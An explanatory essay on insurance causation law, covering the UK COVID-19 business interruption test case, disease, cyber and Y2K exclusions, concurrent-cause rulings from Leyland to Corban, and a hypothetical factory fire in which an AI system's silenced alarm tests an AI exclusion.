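Most small British businesses also had interruption insurance that applied only after property damage. But some had bought extensions covering disease or closure by the authorities, often without requiring property damage. When insurers refused to pay, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, brought a test case on the policyholders' behalf.

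The FCA chose 21 types of policy from eight insurers as a sample and said the result could affect 370,000 policyholders with 700 types of policy from 60 insurers. The parties agreed the procedure on June 1, 2020. The High Court ruled in September, and the appeals went directly to the Supreme Court, which ruled on January 15, 2021.

The UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) sorts the disputed wording into four kinds:

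- **Disease clauses** covered interruption resulting from a notifiable disease at the premises or within a given distance of them.
- **Prevention of access clauses** covered interruption when a public authority's restrictions stopped the policyholder from entering or using the premises.
- **Hybrid clauses** required both disease and restrictions, and some of them set no distance.
- **Trends clauses** told the insurer how to calculate the loss, by estimating what the business would have earned without the insured event.

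The insurers argued that a few cases near a pub made no difference because the government would have closed every pub anyway. The court disagreed and treated each case as an equal cause of the national restrictions. One case within the distance set by the policy was therefore enough, but the policyholder still had to show that it had occurred.

On prevention of access, the court held that a government instruction could count as a restriction even without legal force, if it was clear and people would reasonably understand that they had to obey it. A business could also claim for losing part of its premises or part of its trade, so a restaurant that had to close its dining room but could still sell takeaways might have a claim. A shop that stayed open with fewer customers would not, because hindrance did not count as prevention.

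The insurers wanted to use the trends clauses to reduce payouts, arguing that frightened customers would have stayed at home even without the closures. The court ruled that the clauses did not allow deductions for other effects of the same pandemic. Without that ruling, a business could have proved its claim and still received very little.

In the end, 14 of the 21 policy types provided cover. The FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023) gives the last figures the regulator collected, as of March 6, 2023. By then, insurers had accepted 43,027 claims and paid £1.407 billion to settle 36,904 of them, about £38,000 each. They had paid another £295 million in interim payments on 1,074 unsettled claims, which were evidently much larger. The figures leave out insurers with five or fewer claims and policies that counted as large risks, so the full cost was higher.

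Comparing the 43,027 accepted claims with the 370,000 policyholders overstates how many businesses have gone without money they were owed. The 370,000 includes everyone whose policy might have been affected, and a third of the sampled policy types turned out to provide no cover. Stewarts, a London law firm that acts for policyholders, uses the comparison in *An open letter to the FCA* (2025) to suggest that many businesses are still owed money, though its criticism of delay is fair.

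Policyholders have since won wider cover in further cases, including some over clauses that required disease at the premises themselves. When Stewarts wrote, it was still unsettled how a business could prove that someone with COVID-19 was on its premises in March 2020, when few people could get a test. The firm wrote to the FCA asking it to stop insurers from refusing claims as too late, because the usual six-year limit would begin to expire in March 2026. Trade bodies representing more than 155,000 venues signed the letter. The regulator declined in January. FCA (2026) explains that the test case responded to urgent and widespread uncertainty, and that policyholders were now using the courts effectively by themselves.

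Insurers then won the largest remaining dispute. During the lockdowns, the government's furlough scheme had reimbursed most of the wages of employees who were sent home. Insurers deducted this money from claims, about £1 billion across the market according to Solicitors Journal's *Gatwick Investment v Liberty Mutual* (2026). Hotels and racecourses challenged the deductions because they had still had to pay the wages first. Five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously sided with the insurers in *Bath Racecourse Company Ltd v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe SE* (2026). The policies allowed insurers to deduct savings on any expense that fell because of the insured event, and in economic terms the government's refunds reduced the businesses' wage costs.

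Courts are still ruling on some very large COVID-19 claims. HFW's *Rectification Refused In Claim For Covid-19 BI Losses* (2026) describes a June 2026 High Court ruling on part of a €160 million claim against Generali by a group of hotel, spa and restaurant operators. The operators said that their 2019 policy should have kept any better terms from the 2018 one. Their broker had raised the idea before renewal, but the judge found that nobody had formally agreed to it. Law360's *Aviva Not Liable For Oxford Colleges' COVID Losses* reports another case, in which a judge ruled that Aviva did not have to pay a group of Oxford colleges that claimed £62 million in losses.

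### Reinsurers exclude communicable disease

The Lloyd's Market Association in London published a new exclusion for property policies, LMA5393, on March 25, 2020, two days after Britain's first lockdown began and before courts had ruled on COVID-19 claims.

LMA5393 is much wider than ISO's 2006 form. ISO excluded loss "caused by or resulting from" a microorganism, while LMA5393 also excludes loss that occurs "concurrently or in any sequence with" a communicable disease, whatever else contributed. It also applies to the fear or threat of disease, whether actual or perceived, so an insurer need not show that anyone was ill. Its definition includes any disease that one organism can pass to another by any route. The clause also excludes the cost of cleaning and testing, and it overrides any extensions elsewhere in the policy, where British businesses had found cover.

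Read literally, the exclusion is too broad. It would apply to a warehouse that burns down during a pandemic, because the fire happened "concurrently" with a communicable disease. Few insurers would refuse that claim, and a court would probably not let them, but the policyholder would have to rely on the good sense of the insurer or the judge.

Reinsurers dealt with this problem by writing some cover back in. LMA5503, the association's clause for property reinsurance treaties, excludes any loss connected with a communicable disease, regardless of other causes. It then restores cover for physical damage from listed perils such as fire, windstorm, earthquake, flood and riot, and for income lost as a direct result. If a hotel burned down during a lockdown, the treaty would pay its share of the insurer's payout for rebuilding and for income lost because of the fire, but not for income the hotel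 had lost by closing.

Reinsurers had good reason to want this wording in their treaties by the main renewal date of January 1, 2021, because their older treaties often covered pandemics without mentioning them. Covéa, an insurer that had paid nurseries and other childcare businesses for losses from closing in the first lockdown, claimed on its property catastrophe treaty. Its reinsurer objected that a pandemic was not a "catastrophe" within the meaning of the treaty. The English Court of Appeal ruled for Covéa in 2024.

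Once reinsurance treaties excluded disease, a primary insurer that kept selling the old disease extensions would have borne the whole loss itself, as with terrorism after September 11. Primary insurers therefore wanted their exclusions to match their reinsurers', so clauses that restored cover for listed perils spread among them.

Liability insurers faced less risk from COVID-19. ISO had offered an optional communicable disease exclusion for general liability policies since 2009, and few customers or visitors could prove where they had caught the virus. Of the 2,227 cases in the Pennsylvania tracker in early 2022, only 16 involved liability cover.

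### Event cancellation

Insurers had openly sold pandemic cover in one kind of policy, event cancellation. These policies reimburse organisers for their costs, and often their lost profits, if something beyond their control forces them to cancel or postpone. After SARS, insurers commonly excluded communicable disease from them but would add the cover back for an extra premium. Some organisers of large events bought it, but many did not.

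The best-known buyer was the All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis championships. It reportedly paid about £1.5 million a year for pandemic cover for 17 years, or roughly £25 million in all, and expected to receive about £114 million when it cancelled the 2020 tournament. But organisers everywhere cancelled events within a few weeks that year, and insurers had to pay all those who had bought disease cover. Munich Re put its COVID-19 losses for the year at more than €3 billion, with cancelled and postponed events the largest part.

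Event cancellation policies dealt with disease expressly, so the courts had less to interpret. These policies accounted for 92 of the cases in the American tracker, about 4%. Insurers stopped offering the write-back for COVID-19 almost as soon as the outbreak became serious, and for a time organisers could hardly buy any disease cover.

### Pandemic cover in 2026

Ordinary property policies in the United States and Britain now seldom cover pandemics. American insurers still use the 2006 exclusion, and courts have repeatedly ruled that closure without physical damage is not covered. British insurers have rewritten or removed most of the disease extensions at issue in the test case. Proposals for a government backstop failed in Washington, so businesses cannot buy subsidised cover.

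Some specialist insurers again sell disease cover for events, usually with low limits and an exclusion for any outbreak that has already begun. British property insurers that still offer a disease extension tend to list the diseases covered, leave out COVID-19 and require a case on the premises. A hotel that has to close because of legionella in its pipes can still claim.

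## How do courts decide when an excluded peril and an insured one cause a loss together?

The COVID-19 test case depended partly on whether a few infections near a pub could count as a cause of the pub's closure. A similar dispute arises when an excluded peril combines with an insured one. For example, the sea may flood a house already damaged by wind, or a fire may spread because someone switched off an alarm.

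English courts look for the dominant cause, and if an insured cause and an excluded one are equal, the exclusion applies. California courts also look for the dominant cause when policyholders claim for their own property, but under a liability policy they make the insurer pay if an insured act was enough to make the policyholder liable. American property policies commonly include an anti-concurrent causation clause, which excludes a loss if an excluded peril contributed to it, even if that peril wasn't the dominant cause. Courts in a few states refuse to enforce these clauses when an insured peril was the dominant cause.

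### The torpedoed ship

During the First World War, a German submarine torpedoed a ship 25 miles from Le Havre. The ship's policy covered the perils of the sea but not the consequences of hostilities. Tugs helped it into the outer harbour, where a gale bumped it against the quay. The harbour authorities feared it would sink there and block the quay, so they ordered it to a berth by the outer breakwater. For two days it grounded at each low tide and floated again at each high tide, until its bulkheads gave way and it sank. The owners sued their insurer in *Leyland Shipping Co Ltd v Norwich Union Fire Insurance Society Ltd* (1918).

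The owners blamed the sea, an insured peril that had acted last. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the ship had sunk because of the torpedo, so the war exclusion applied (Browne Jacobson, *Proximate cause focus*, 2023).

In insurance law, the "proximate" cause of a loss now means the dominant one, even if another cause was nearer in time. The torpedo was the proximate cause here because the ship was never out of danger after it hit, and tides and a gale would not have sunk a sound ship in harbour. If the owners had repaired the ship and another gale had sunk it a year later, the sea would have been the proximate cause.

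### English law lets the exclusion win a tie

Sometimes neither cause is dominant. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Wayne Tank & Pump Co. Ltd. v. Employers' Liability Assurance Corporation Ltd* (1973). Wayne Tank had installed equipment at a plasticine factory to store stearine, a waxy substance, and pump it through a plastic pipe wrapped in heating tape, which kept the stearine liquid. A Wayne Tank employee switched on the heating and left it unattended. The pipe could not withstand the heat, and the resulting fire destroyed the factory.

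Wayne Tank claimed on its public liability insurance, which excluded damage caused by the nature of goods it had supplied. The unsuitable pipe was therefore an excluded cause, while the employee's carelessness was an insured one. The insurer won. Lord Justice Roskill said that if two causes operate at the same time and the policy expressly excludes one of them, the insurer does not pay. On this view, the insurer never promised to pay for damage caused by defective goods, even if carelessness also contributed.

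CMS's *Proximate cause back on track* describes the judges' comments on equal causes as obiter, meaning the decision did not depend on them and later courts did not have to follow them. The Court of Appeal still confirmed them in *Midland Mainline*, where train companies claimed for business lost to speed restrictions after a fatal derailment.

The result is different if the policy merely fails to insure the other cause. In *J J Lloyd Instruments Limited v Northern Star Insurance Co Ltd* (1987), a rough sea and a boat's defective design together caused the loss. The policy covered the rough sea and neither covered nor excluded bad design, so the owners recovered.

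Policyholders' lawyers dislike this distinction. Fenchurch Law's *Concurrent proximate causes and insurance claims* gives the example of a business with two policies, each covering one cause and excluding the other. If both causes contribute equally to a loss, neither insurer pays, although the business has bought insurance against both. Wayne Tank could have been in this position if it had also held a product liability policy that excluded its employees' carelessness. *Revisiting Concurrent Causation and Principles in English Insurance Law*, a 2021 journal article, argues that the rule is wrongly treated as settled. But the Supreme Court restated the rule in 2021 and the Court of Appeal applied it in 2023, so a policyholder would probably have to persuade the Supreme Court to overturn it.

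### When thousands of causes act together

In the COVID-19 test case, the insurers argued that the infections near a pub made no difference. They relied on the "but for" test, under which something causes a loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. The same argument applies to the infections around any other pub, so the test implies that no group of infections caused the national closures.

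The judges used an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, retold in *The law of causation*, a blog post on the ruling. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen could have done it. No single push is necessary, so under the "but for" test nobody is responsible. The court held that an insured event can be a proximate cause when it combines with many similar uninsured events to cause a loss, even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient.

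Policyholders won because the infections outside the radius were uninsured, not excluded. Fenchurch Law warns that the ruling may also hurt policyholders. English judges used to be reluctant to find more than one proximate cause, so the *Wayne Tank* rule did not apply in most disputes. If judges now find several causes more readily, an excluded cause will more often be among them.

In 1942 a bomb fell near the site of the University of Exeter's buildings and did not explode. In 2021 a bomb disposal team set it off in a controlled explosion, which damaged the buildings. The university's insurer, Allianz, refused to pay because the policy excluded loss "occasioned by war". The trial judge decided that the war was the only proximate cause. Hailsham Chambers' *A blast from the past* notes that the Court of Appeal instead found two causes of about equal effect, the war and the explosion. The university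 lost both times, but the appeal court's approach is easier for insurers, because Allianz did not need to show that the events of 1942 mattered more than the decision to detonate the bomb in 2021.

### The hair-trigger pistol

The California Supreme Court took the opposite approach in a liability insurance case decided the same year as *Wayne Tank*, *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Partridge* (1973). A hunter had filed down the trigger mechanism of his pistol so that it would fire at a light touch. In 1969, he and a friend were shooting jackrabbits from the windows of his moving car, with another friend, Vanida Neilson, between them. When he drove off the road to keep a rabbit in his headlights, the car hit a bump and the pistol went off, paralysing Neilson.

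She sued him for $500,000. State Farm had sold him a car policy with a limit of $15,000 and a home policy with a limit of $25,000. It paid the $15,000, but the home policy's liability section excluded injuries "arising out of" the use of a motor vehicle. The court ordered State Farm to pay under both policies because Partridge had been negligent twice, and filing the trigger was enough on its own to make him fully liable. If he had lent the pistol to a friend who then drove over the bump, both men would have been liable and each man's insurer would have had to pay. The judges saw no reason for State Farm to pay less just because one man had done both things.

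In his dissent in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance v. Partridge*, Justice Clark argued that the parties had meant to keep car accidents out of the home policy and that State Farm had no doubt set its price accordingly. That is the more natural reading of the exclusion, since the injury did arise out of the use of a car. The majority's example also proves less than it seems to, because whether someone is liable is a different question from whether a policy insures that liability. Sixteen years later, Justice Kaufman reversed the example by imagining that the man who filed the trigger had only car insurance and the driver had only home insurance. Both men would be liable, but neither would be covered.

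Wayne Tank had also been careless in two ways, one insured and one excluded. A Californian court would probably have ordered the insurer to pay if it had treated the unsuitable pipe and the employee's carelessness as independent causes.

### Why the pistol rule stops at liability insurance

Homeowners soon tried to use *Partridge* in claims for damage to their own property. All-risks home policies excluded floods and landslides but usually did not exclude other people's negligence, and homeowners could often blame the damage on someone's negligence. In 1982 a federal appeals court let owners of flooded homes pursue insurance claims by arguing that a water district had failed to provide adequate flood defences.

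In *Garvey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co* (1989), the California Supreme Court ruled that a property policy does not cover a loss merely because an insured peril was one of its causes. Jack and Rita Garvey had noticed in 1978 that an extension was pulling away from their house. Their policy excluded damage from earth movement, and they blamed the builder. The trial judge had ruled that the builder's negligence was one of the causes, which was enough for cover. A jury had awarded them $47,000 in policy benefits and general damages, and $1 million in punitive damages.

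The Supreme Court held that the *Partridge* rule applied only to liability insurance. A liability insurer agrees to cover the policyholder's negligence, so it makes sense to ask whether an insured act of negligence created the liability. A property insurer agrees to cover some physical dangers and exclude others, and sets its price accordingly. If one insured cause were enough for a property claim to succeed, an "all risk" policy would become an "all loss" policy. The court sent the Garveys' claim back for a jury to decide whether the moving earth or the negligent building work was the "efficient proximate cause".

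The court had used that phrase in *Sabella v. Wisler* (1963), in which a badly installed sewer pipe leaked and made the ground under a house sink. The policy excluded sinking ground but not a builder's negligence, and the owners won. The court defined the efficient cause partly as the one that "sets others in motion". In *Garvey* it preferred "predominant", because a jury might take "sets others in motion" to mean whatever triggered the loss, however minor. If someone drops a match in a warehouse full of illegally stored fireworks, the match is the trigger, but a jury might well think the fireworks were the predominant cause.

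*Partridge* remains the rule for liability insurance in California. Farella Braun + Martel's *New California Supreme Court Decision Reaffirms Concurrent Proximate Cause Rule* describes a pollution case in which the state government could not tell how much of the damage came from two insured overflows. The insurers argued that the state therefore had no claim, but the court let the claim go ahead.

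### Insurers rewrite the policy, and Katrina tests it

In the 1980s, property insurers tried to prevent these arguments by putting new wording at the head of a list of exclusions, which usually included floods, earth movement and war. The wording was similar to the nuclear clause of 1957, which had excluded contamination whatever else contributed to it. Under a typical version, the insurer does not pay for a loss caused "directly or indirectly" by a listed peril, "regardless of any other cause or event contributing concurrently or in any sequence".

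Hurricane Katrina severely tested these anti-concurrent causation clauses when it struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. Home policies in Mississippi covered wind but excluded flooding. The hurricane brought both, because its wind pushed the sea ashore in a storm surge, and many owners had little evidence of which had destroyed their homes.

In *Leonard v. Nationwide* (2007), the insurer had paid for a small amount of wind damage and refused the rest because flooding had caused it. The federal appeals court upheld the clause, ruling that the policy covered only damage "caused exclusively by wind", so the insurer did not have to pay for damage that wind and water had caused together. The same court then ruled for State Farm in another Katrina case, overturning a trial judge who had found the clause ambiguous. JURIST's *Federal appeals court finds State Farm policy clause unambigious in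 Katrina case* (2007) quotes the ruling, under which the clause excludes any loss that would not have occurred without the excluded event.

The federal judges were predicting how Mississippi's courts would interpret the clause, and the Mississippi Supreme Court later decided they were wrong, according to Insurance Journal's *The Mississippi Supreme Court's Anti-Concurrent Clause Decision* (2009). The court's *Margaret Corban v. United Services Automobile Association* (2009) concerned a couple whose home stood several hundred feet from the shore. They claimed $1,607,926. A separate flood policy paid its $350,000 maximum and the home policy paid $83,904, leaving about $1.17 million unpaid. The insurer's engineers blamed flooding for all the damage to the ground-floor living area, but the couple's experts said wind had destroyed the buildings before the water arrived.

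The Mississippi court reasoned that an owner's right to payment arises when the loss happens. If wind tears off a roof at 8 a.m., a flood at 10 a.m. cannot take away the owner's right to payment for it. The words "in any sequence" seemed to allow that, but they conflicted with other terms that valued the property at the time of loss, so the court read the ambiguity in the owners' favour. It also read "concurrently" narrowly, so that the clause excluded damage only if wind and water struck at the same time and acted together to cause it.

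Insurers disagreed about what the clause meant. The couple's insurer, USAA, gave the example of a carpet that is soaked by rain through a damaged roof and later destroyed by the storm surge. USAA accepted that it would have to pay for drying and cleaning the carpet, but not for a new one. Nationwide, which was not a party to the case, argued for a stricter reading. It said that nobody could determine the loss until the hurricane was over, and that the clause excluded whatever the surge would have destroyed anyway. Otherwise, it objected, the insurer would be paying to clean a carpet that no longer existed. The court rejected this reading as unreasonable. Under it, a homeowner whose roof blew off before the surge arrived would have less cover than a neighbour on higher ground with the same wind damage.

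Disputes over evidence continued after the ruling, because someone still had to work out what the wind had destroyed before the water came. The buildings were insured against all risks, so the insurer had to prove what the flood had done. The contents were insured only against listed perils, so the owners had to prove that wind had damaged their belongings.

### States that refuse to enforce the clause

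Most American states enforce anti-concurrent causation clauses, at least when the two perils actually combined to cause the loss. California, Washington, West Virginia and North Dakota are the main exceptions. Courts there make the insurer pay if an insured peril was the predominant cause of the loss, whatever the clause says.

Courts in California and North Dakota rely on statutes. California's Insurance Code makes an insurer liable when an insured peril is the proximate cause of a loss, and in *Howell v. State Farm* (1990) an appeals court held that an insurer cannot avoid this rule through policy wording. A fire had destroyed the plants holding a slope together, and heavy rain later caused a landslide. The policy covered fire but excluded landslides, regardless of what else contributed to them. The court held that the owner could recover if the fire was the predominant cause.

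Washington and West Virginia reached a similar result without such a statute. In *Safeco v. Hirschmann* (1989), Washington's highest court refused to let an insurer use policy wording to avoid the predominant-cause rule after wind and rain led to a landslide that destroyed a house. West Virginia's court did the same in 1998 for homes hit by rocks that fell from the wall of an old quarry.

Insurers in these states cannot change the rule about which cause counts, but they can still exclude a particular combination of causes if they name it clearly. In *Julian v. Hartford* (2005), the policy excluded weather that contributed to an excluded event such as a landslide. The California Supreme Court enforced the exclusion because it considered a landslide caused by rain a separate peril that the insurer had plainly excluded.

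### "Caused by", "arising out of" and "directly or indirectly"

The words that link an exclusion to a loss can matter as much as the peril it names. In England, "caused by" is presumed to refer to the proximate cause, but a policy's wording can displace that presumption, as Gatehouse Chambers' *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the importance of the proximate cause requirement* explains. In the 2023 case it describes, a pipe ruptured at a garage and the leaking petrol caused damage. Allianz relied on an exclusion for damage caused by pollution or contamination. The appeal judges ruled against it by two to one because, although the petrol was pollution, the rupture was the proximate cause, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Pollution exclusions and proximate cause*. The trial judge had ruled for Allianz, so the four judges who considered the wording split evenly. "Occasioned by" has a similar meaning,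 and both sides in the Exeter case accepted that the court had to look for the proximate cause, according to Clifford Chance's *Causation in exclusion clauses* (2024).

"Arising out of" requires a looser causal link. In *Partridge*, the court said that in a grant of cover the phrase includes almost any causal connection with the car. In an exclusion it has a narrower meaning, because California courts read cover broadly and exclusions narrowly. Texas law is less favorable to policyholders. In *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court treated "arising out of" as requiring only that the loss would not have happened without the named cause, and "due to", the wording of the exclusion at issue, as requiring a more direct link.

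In England, an exclusion for loss caused "directly or indirectly" by a peril does not require that peril to be the proximate cause. That is why insurers won the case of the officer killed by a train during the wartime blackout, and the case brought by the pipeline owner Nord Stream, decided in 2026. Californian judges have given these words much less effect. In *Brooks v. Metropolitan Life* (1945), a man with incurable cancer died in a fire that a healthy person would have escaped. His accident policy excluded death caused "wholly or partly, directly or indirectly" by disease, but the court still allowed the claim because the fire was the main cause.

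### A plant fire with an AI system involved

Suppose an electrical fault starts a fire in a factory's switch room at night. The AI system that runs the plant mistakes the heat alarm for a false reading and silences it. By the time anyone notices, the fire has caused $10 million of damage. Experts agree that if the alarm had sounded, the night crew would have put the fire out after $1 million of damage. The factory's all-risks property policy excludes "loss caused by an artificial intelligence system", a simpler phrase than insurers use in practice.

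The AI had no part in the first $1 million of damage, so the insurer should have to pay that under any of the rules. The dispute is over the other $9 million, which would not have occurred without both the electrical fault and the silenced alarm.

| Rule | What the insurer pays | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant cause (*Leyland*) | Probably $10 million | The fault started the fire, and the AI only failed to limit it |
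| Equal causes in England (*Wayne Tank*) | $1 million | The exclusion wins a tie |
| Predominant cause in California (*Garvey*) | Probably $10 million | The insurer must prove that the AI mattered more than the fault |
| Anti-concurrent clause, where courts enforce it | $1 million | The AI contributed to the rest of the damage |
| Anti-concurrent clause in California or Washington | Probably $10 million | Courts there apply the predominant-cause rule anyway |

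In England, the result depends on whether the judge finds one proximate cause or two. The policyholder would argue that the electrical fault, like the torpedo, started the damage and that later mistakes only failed to contain it. The insurer would reply that nine-tenths of the damage would have been avoided if the alarm had sounded. After the COVID-19 and Exeter rulings, a judge might well find two equal causes, in which case the policyholder would lose $9 million.

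The COVID-19 ruling could also help the insurer if someone had left the sprinklers off as well, and the plant would have burned down even with a working alarm. The policyholder could argue that the AI made no difference. The insurer could reply with the Supreme Court's example of people pushing a bus, in which nobody's push was necessary but everyone's counted as a cause. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, because the Supreme Court used that example to show that an insured cause could trigger cover, not that an excluded cause could defeat it.

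Under an anti-concurrent clause, whether the factory recovers the first $1 million depends on the evidence. If nobody could say how far the fire had spread before a working alarm would have made a difference, the insurer could cite *Leonard* and refuse to pay for damage that cannot be divided. *Corban* would help the factory more, because the switch room burned before the silenced alarm made any difference, so the factory already had a right to payment for it.

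Changing "caused by" to "directly or indirectly caused by" would probably cost the policyholder the $9 million in England, but not in California. California and some other states also set minimum terms for fire insurance by statute, so a court there might not let an AI exclusion take away fire cover.

The *Partridge* rule would apply if the fire spread to a neighbour's warehouse and the neighbour sued. Suppose the factory's liability policy has the same exclusion, and the company had neglected its wiring as well as relying on the AI to handle alarms. In California the insurer would have to pay the neighbour's claim, up to the policy limit, because neglecting the wiring is an insured act that makes the company liable by itself. If the company had maintained its wiring, its only negligence would involve the AI and it would have no cover, so the more careful company would be worse off. In England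 both companies could lose their cover, the careless one under the rule in *Wayne Tank*.

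## Do insurers withdraw cover before or after the first large loss?

Insurers have done both. American insurers excluded nuclear accidents about twenty years before Three Mile Island, but they excluded terrorism only after September 11. The table compares the dates for seven perils.

| Peril | When insurers removed it from ordinary policies | First large claims | Before or after? |
|---|---|---|---|
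| War on land (Britain) | 1936–37 | The Blitz, 1940–41, which the government paid for | Before |
| Nuclear accident (US) | 1957–58 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Before |
| Terrorism (US) | From late 2001 | September 11, 2001 | After |
| Viruses | 2007 in the US, 2020 in London | COVID-19, 2020 | Before in the US, after in London |
| Year 2000 date fault (US) | 1998 | None | Before |
| Cyber (London) | 2003 for ships and cargo, 2020 for property | NotPetya, 2017 | Before for ships and cargo, after for property |
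| Generative AI (US) | From January 2026 | No insured loss on a similar scale so far | Before, so far |

Insurers acted early in most of these cases, but the table leaves out any risk that worried them and that they kept covering. Early exclusions also tended to follow a warning. British insurers had read about Japanese bombing raids, and ISO, which drafts the standard American forms, wrote its virus exclusion three years after SARS. Large lawsuits over generative AI also came before the AI exclusions. CSIS notes that the AI company Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, but it paid from its own funds.

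### The year 2000 exclusions

Programmers had for decades stored years as two digits to save memory, so "00" could mean 1900 or 2000. In the late 1990s nobody knew how many systems would fail on January 1, 2000, but any failures would happen everywhere at about the same time. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Law Bulletin* gives the example of a warehouse freezer that shuts off and ruins a grocery company's food. The grocer could claim on its property policy or sue the warehouse, which would claim on its liability policy.

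Insurers told regulators that such a loss would be no accident, because a business could fix its software in time. FindLaw compares a business that fails to do so to a homeowner in Alaska who leaves an outdoor pool full over the winter. The argument is reasonable for a company's own software but weaker for other people's software, which the company cannot reprogram. ISO's property exclusion applied to faults in both.

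Kowatch's *ISO Form & Endorsement Changes* records that many states had approved ISO's new forms by February 1998. The property exclusion was mandatory for insurers using ISO's forms, and ISO presented it as a clarification of what policies already excluded. The liability exclusions were optional. ISO's *Exclusion* (1997), the version for faulty products and completed work, removed cover for injury or damage arising "directly or indirectly" out of a date failure. The exclusions also applied to advice, inspections and repairs related to date failures, so a consultant who had checked a client's systems could lose cover.

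ISO drafted write-backs at the same time. Two restored liability cover for products or operations listed in the policy. ISO normally helps insurers with pricing, but it offered no guidance here because no credible statistics existed. A third write-back paid up to $25,000 a year for lost income, even if nothing was physically damaged and the business stayed open. Ordinary business interruption cover would not pay in that case.

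State regulators were more cautious about the liability exclusions than about the property exclusion. The Kansas Insurance Department's *Year 2000 Exclusion Endorsements* (1998) told insurers to assess each customer individually and not to use a liability exclusion on a business that had shown its systems were ready. It also urged them to sell limited cover for a reasonable premium, and warned that the commissioner might turn to the legislature if many Kansans could not get it. In Missouri, Schulte's *Year 2000 (Y2K) Coverage and Endorsements* (1999) advised insurers to give 60 days' notice before a renewal and not to add an exclusion partway through a policy. The Texas Department of Insurance required insurers that wrote their own property exclusions to keep covering damage from a covered cause, such as a fire started by a date fault.

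### Why companies sued although little went wrong

Few of the feared Y2K failures happened, and the main lawsuits were about the cost of preventing them. Companies relied on "sue and labor" clauses, which come from marine insurance and require the insurer to reimburse a policyholder for averting an insured loss. If a shipowner pays a tug to pull an insured ship off the rocks, the insurer contributes because it would otherwise have to pay for the ship. GTE, a telephone company, sued for as much as $400 million and Xerox for $183 million, according to FindLaw's *Insurance Coverage For Y2K Costs*.

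In December 2000, Xerox lost the first Y2K insurance case that a court decided. About 18 other businesses were making similar claims at the time, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Wins Out in Y2K Lawsuit* (2000). A Delaware court later dismissed the computer maker Unisys's claim for more than $35 million, according to Digital Insurance's *Court Dismisses Unisys’ Y2K Compliance Suit*.

The Port of Seattle argued that the date fault was a "computer virus", which its policies covered. In *Port of Seattle v. Lexington Insurance* (Agid, 2002), a Washington appeals court rejected this because the fault could not copy itself into other programs. The court held that the fault was an "inherent vice", a weakness in the property itself, which the policies excluded. The port replied that the cause would be external, the change of date. The court compared the software to porous bricks that crack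 in a frost, damage that an earlier court had blamed on the bricks rather than the weather. The sue and labor claim also failed because the port's policies had ended by January 1, 1999, so its insurers would not have had to pay for a failure in 2000.

GTE had spent about $350 million. In *GTE Corp. v. Allendale Mutual Insurance* (2004), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling against it. GTE's policies excluded design defects and inherent vice, and a sue and labor clause does not pay for preventing an excluded loss. The court noted that GTE had known about the problem since at least 1994. A 1996 company report listed possible sources of money for the repairs but did not include insurance.

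GTE's policies dated from 1996 and 1997 and the port's from 1997 and 1998, so insurers won these cases on old exclusions, without the ones ISO had written for Y2K. The new exclusions mattered more for damage from actual failures, but too little damage occurred to test them. The Third Circuit suggested that repairs may be part of the reason so little occurred. Companies and governments had spent more than $250 billion on repairs worldwide, so the quiet start to 2000 does not prove that insurers were wrong to worry in 1998.

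### How insurers took cyber losses out of property policies

London's marine underwriters excluded cyberattacks in November 2003 with the *Institute Cyber Attack Exclusion Clause*, known as CL380. It excludes loss that comes directly or indirectly from using a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". An insurer would not pay if a hacker steered a ship onto rocks, but probably would if a software error did, because nobody meant any harm.

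According to *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a guide from the insurance broker BMS, property underwriters had model clauses from January 2001 that excluded damage from computer viruses but still covered any fire or explosion that followed. But in November 2016 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British insurers' finances, reported that property insurers did not widely use cyber exclusions.

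*Cyber underwriting risk* (Moulder, 2016), the PRA's letter to chief executives, reported that property underwriters accepted that one cyberattack could cause losses on many policies, but had neither excluded nor priced the risk. Aviation underwriters thought the risk was zero or minimal. Moulder also reported some recognition that, as cyberattacks became better known, insurers would find it harder to argue that they had never intended all-risks policies to cover them. The judge who ruled for Merck in 2021 made much the same point.

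Insurers had some reason to be relaxed about malware. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* lists twelve major malware outbreaks from 1999 to 2017. Sobig in 2003 and Mydoom in 2004 each caused more than $35 billion of economic damage, but neither cost insurers a significant amount. WannaCry, in May 2017, cost them only $50–60 million.

NotPetya followed in June and cost insurers more than $3 billion, about 90% of it from silent cover, according to Evans (2018), in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*. That estimate attributes $2 billion to Merck alone, but the company said it had lost roughly $1.4 billion, so the real total may be lower.

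The PRA published its formal expectations eight days after NotPetya, but it had been consulting on them since the previous November. It surveyed insurers in May 2018. Sweeney (2019), in *Cyber underwriting risk*, reported that their estimates of silent exposure in property, marine and aviation insurance ranged from zero to full policy limits. Some insurers thought a cyber event could cost them as much as a major American natural disaster. They blamed their slow progress on a lack of data and expertise, and on market conditions and pressure from brokers. The PRA told them to have a plan by mid-2019.

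*Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019), a Lloyd's bulletin issued on July 4, 2019, required every policy for damage to the policyholder's own property to state whether it covered cyber losses from January 1, 2020. Liability policies and reinsurance treaties were to follow in 2020 and 2021. The definition of "cyber" included accidents as well as attacks. If local law prevented an insurer from changing a policy's wording, Lloyd's expected the insurer to treat cyber losses as covered when it calculated what it could owe.

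Underwriters could therefore have kept the cover by stating it explicitly. Many excluded it instead, using model clauses that the Lloyd's Market Association published that November. The milder of the two property clauses, LMA5400, covers a fire or explosion that follows a computer error but not one that follows an attack. LMA5401 excludes both kinds, along with data lost for any reason, including an ordinary fire. Both clauses are stricter than those of 2001. BMS illustrates the change with a German steel mill where attackers took over the control systems, operators lost control of a blast furnace and the plant suffered massive damage. If such an attack started a fire, the fire would have been insured under the old clauses, but the owner would need a separate cyber policy under the new ones.

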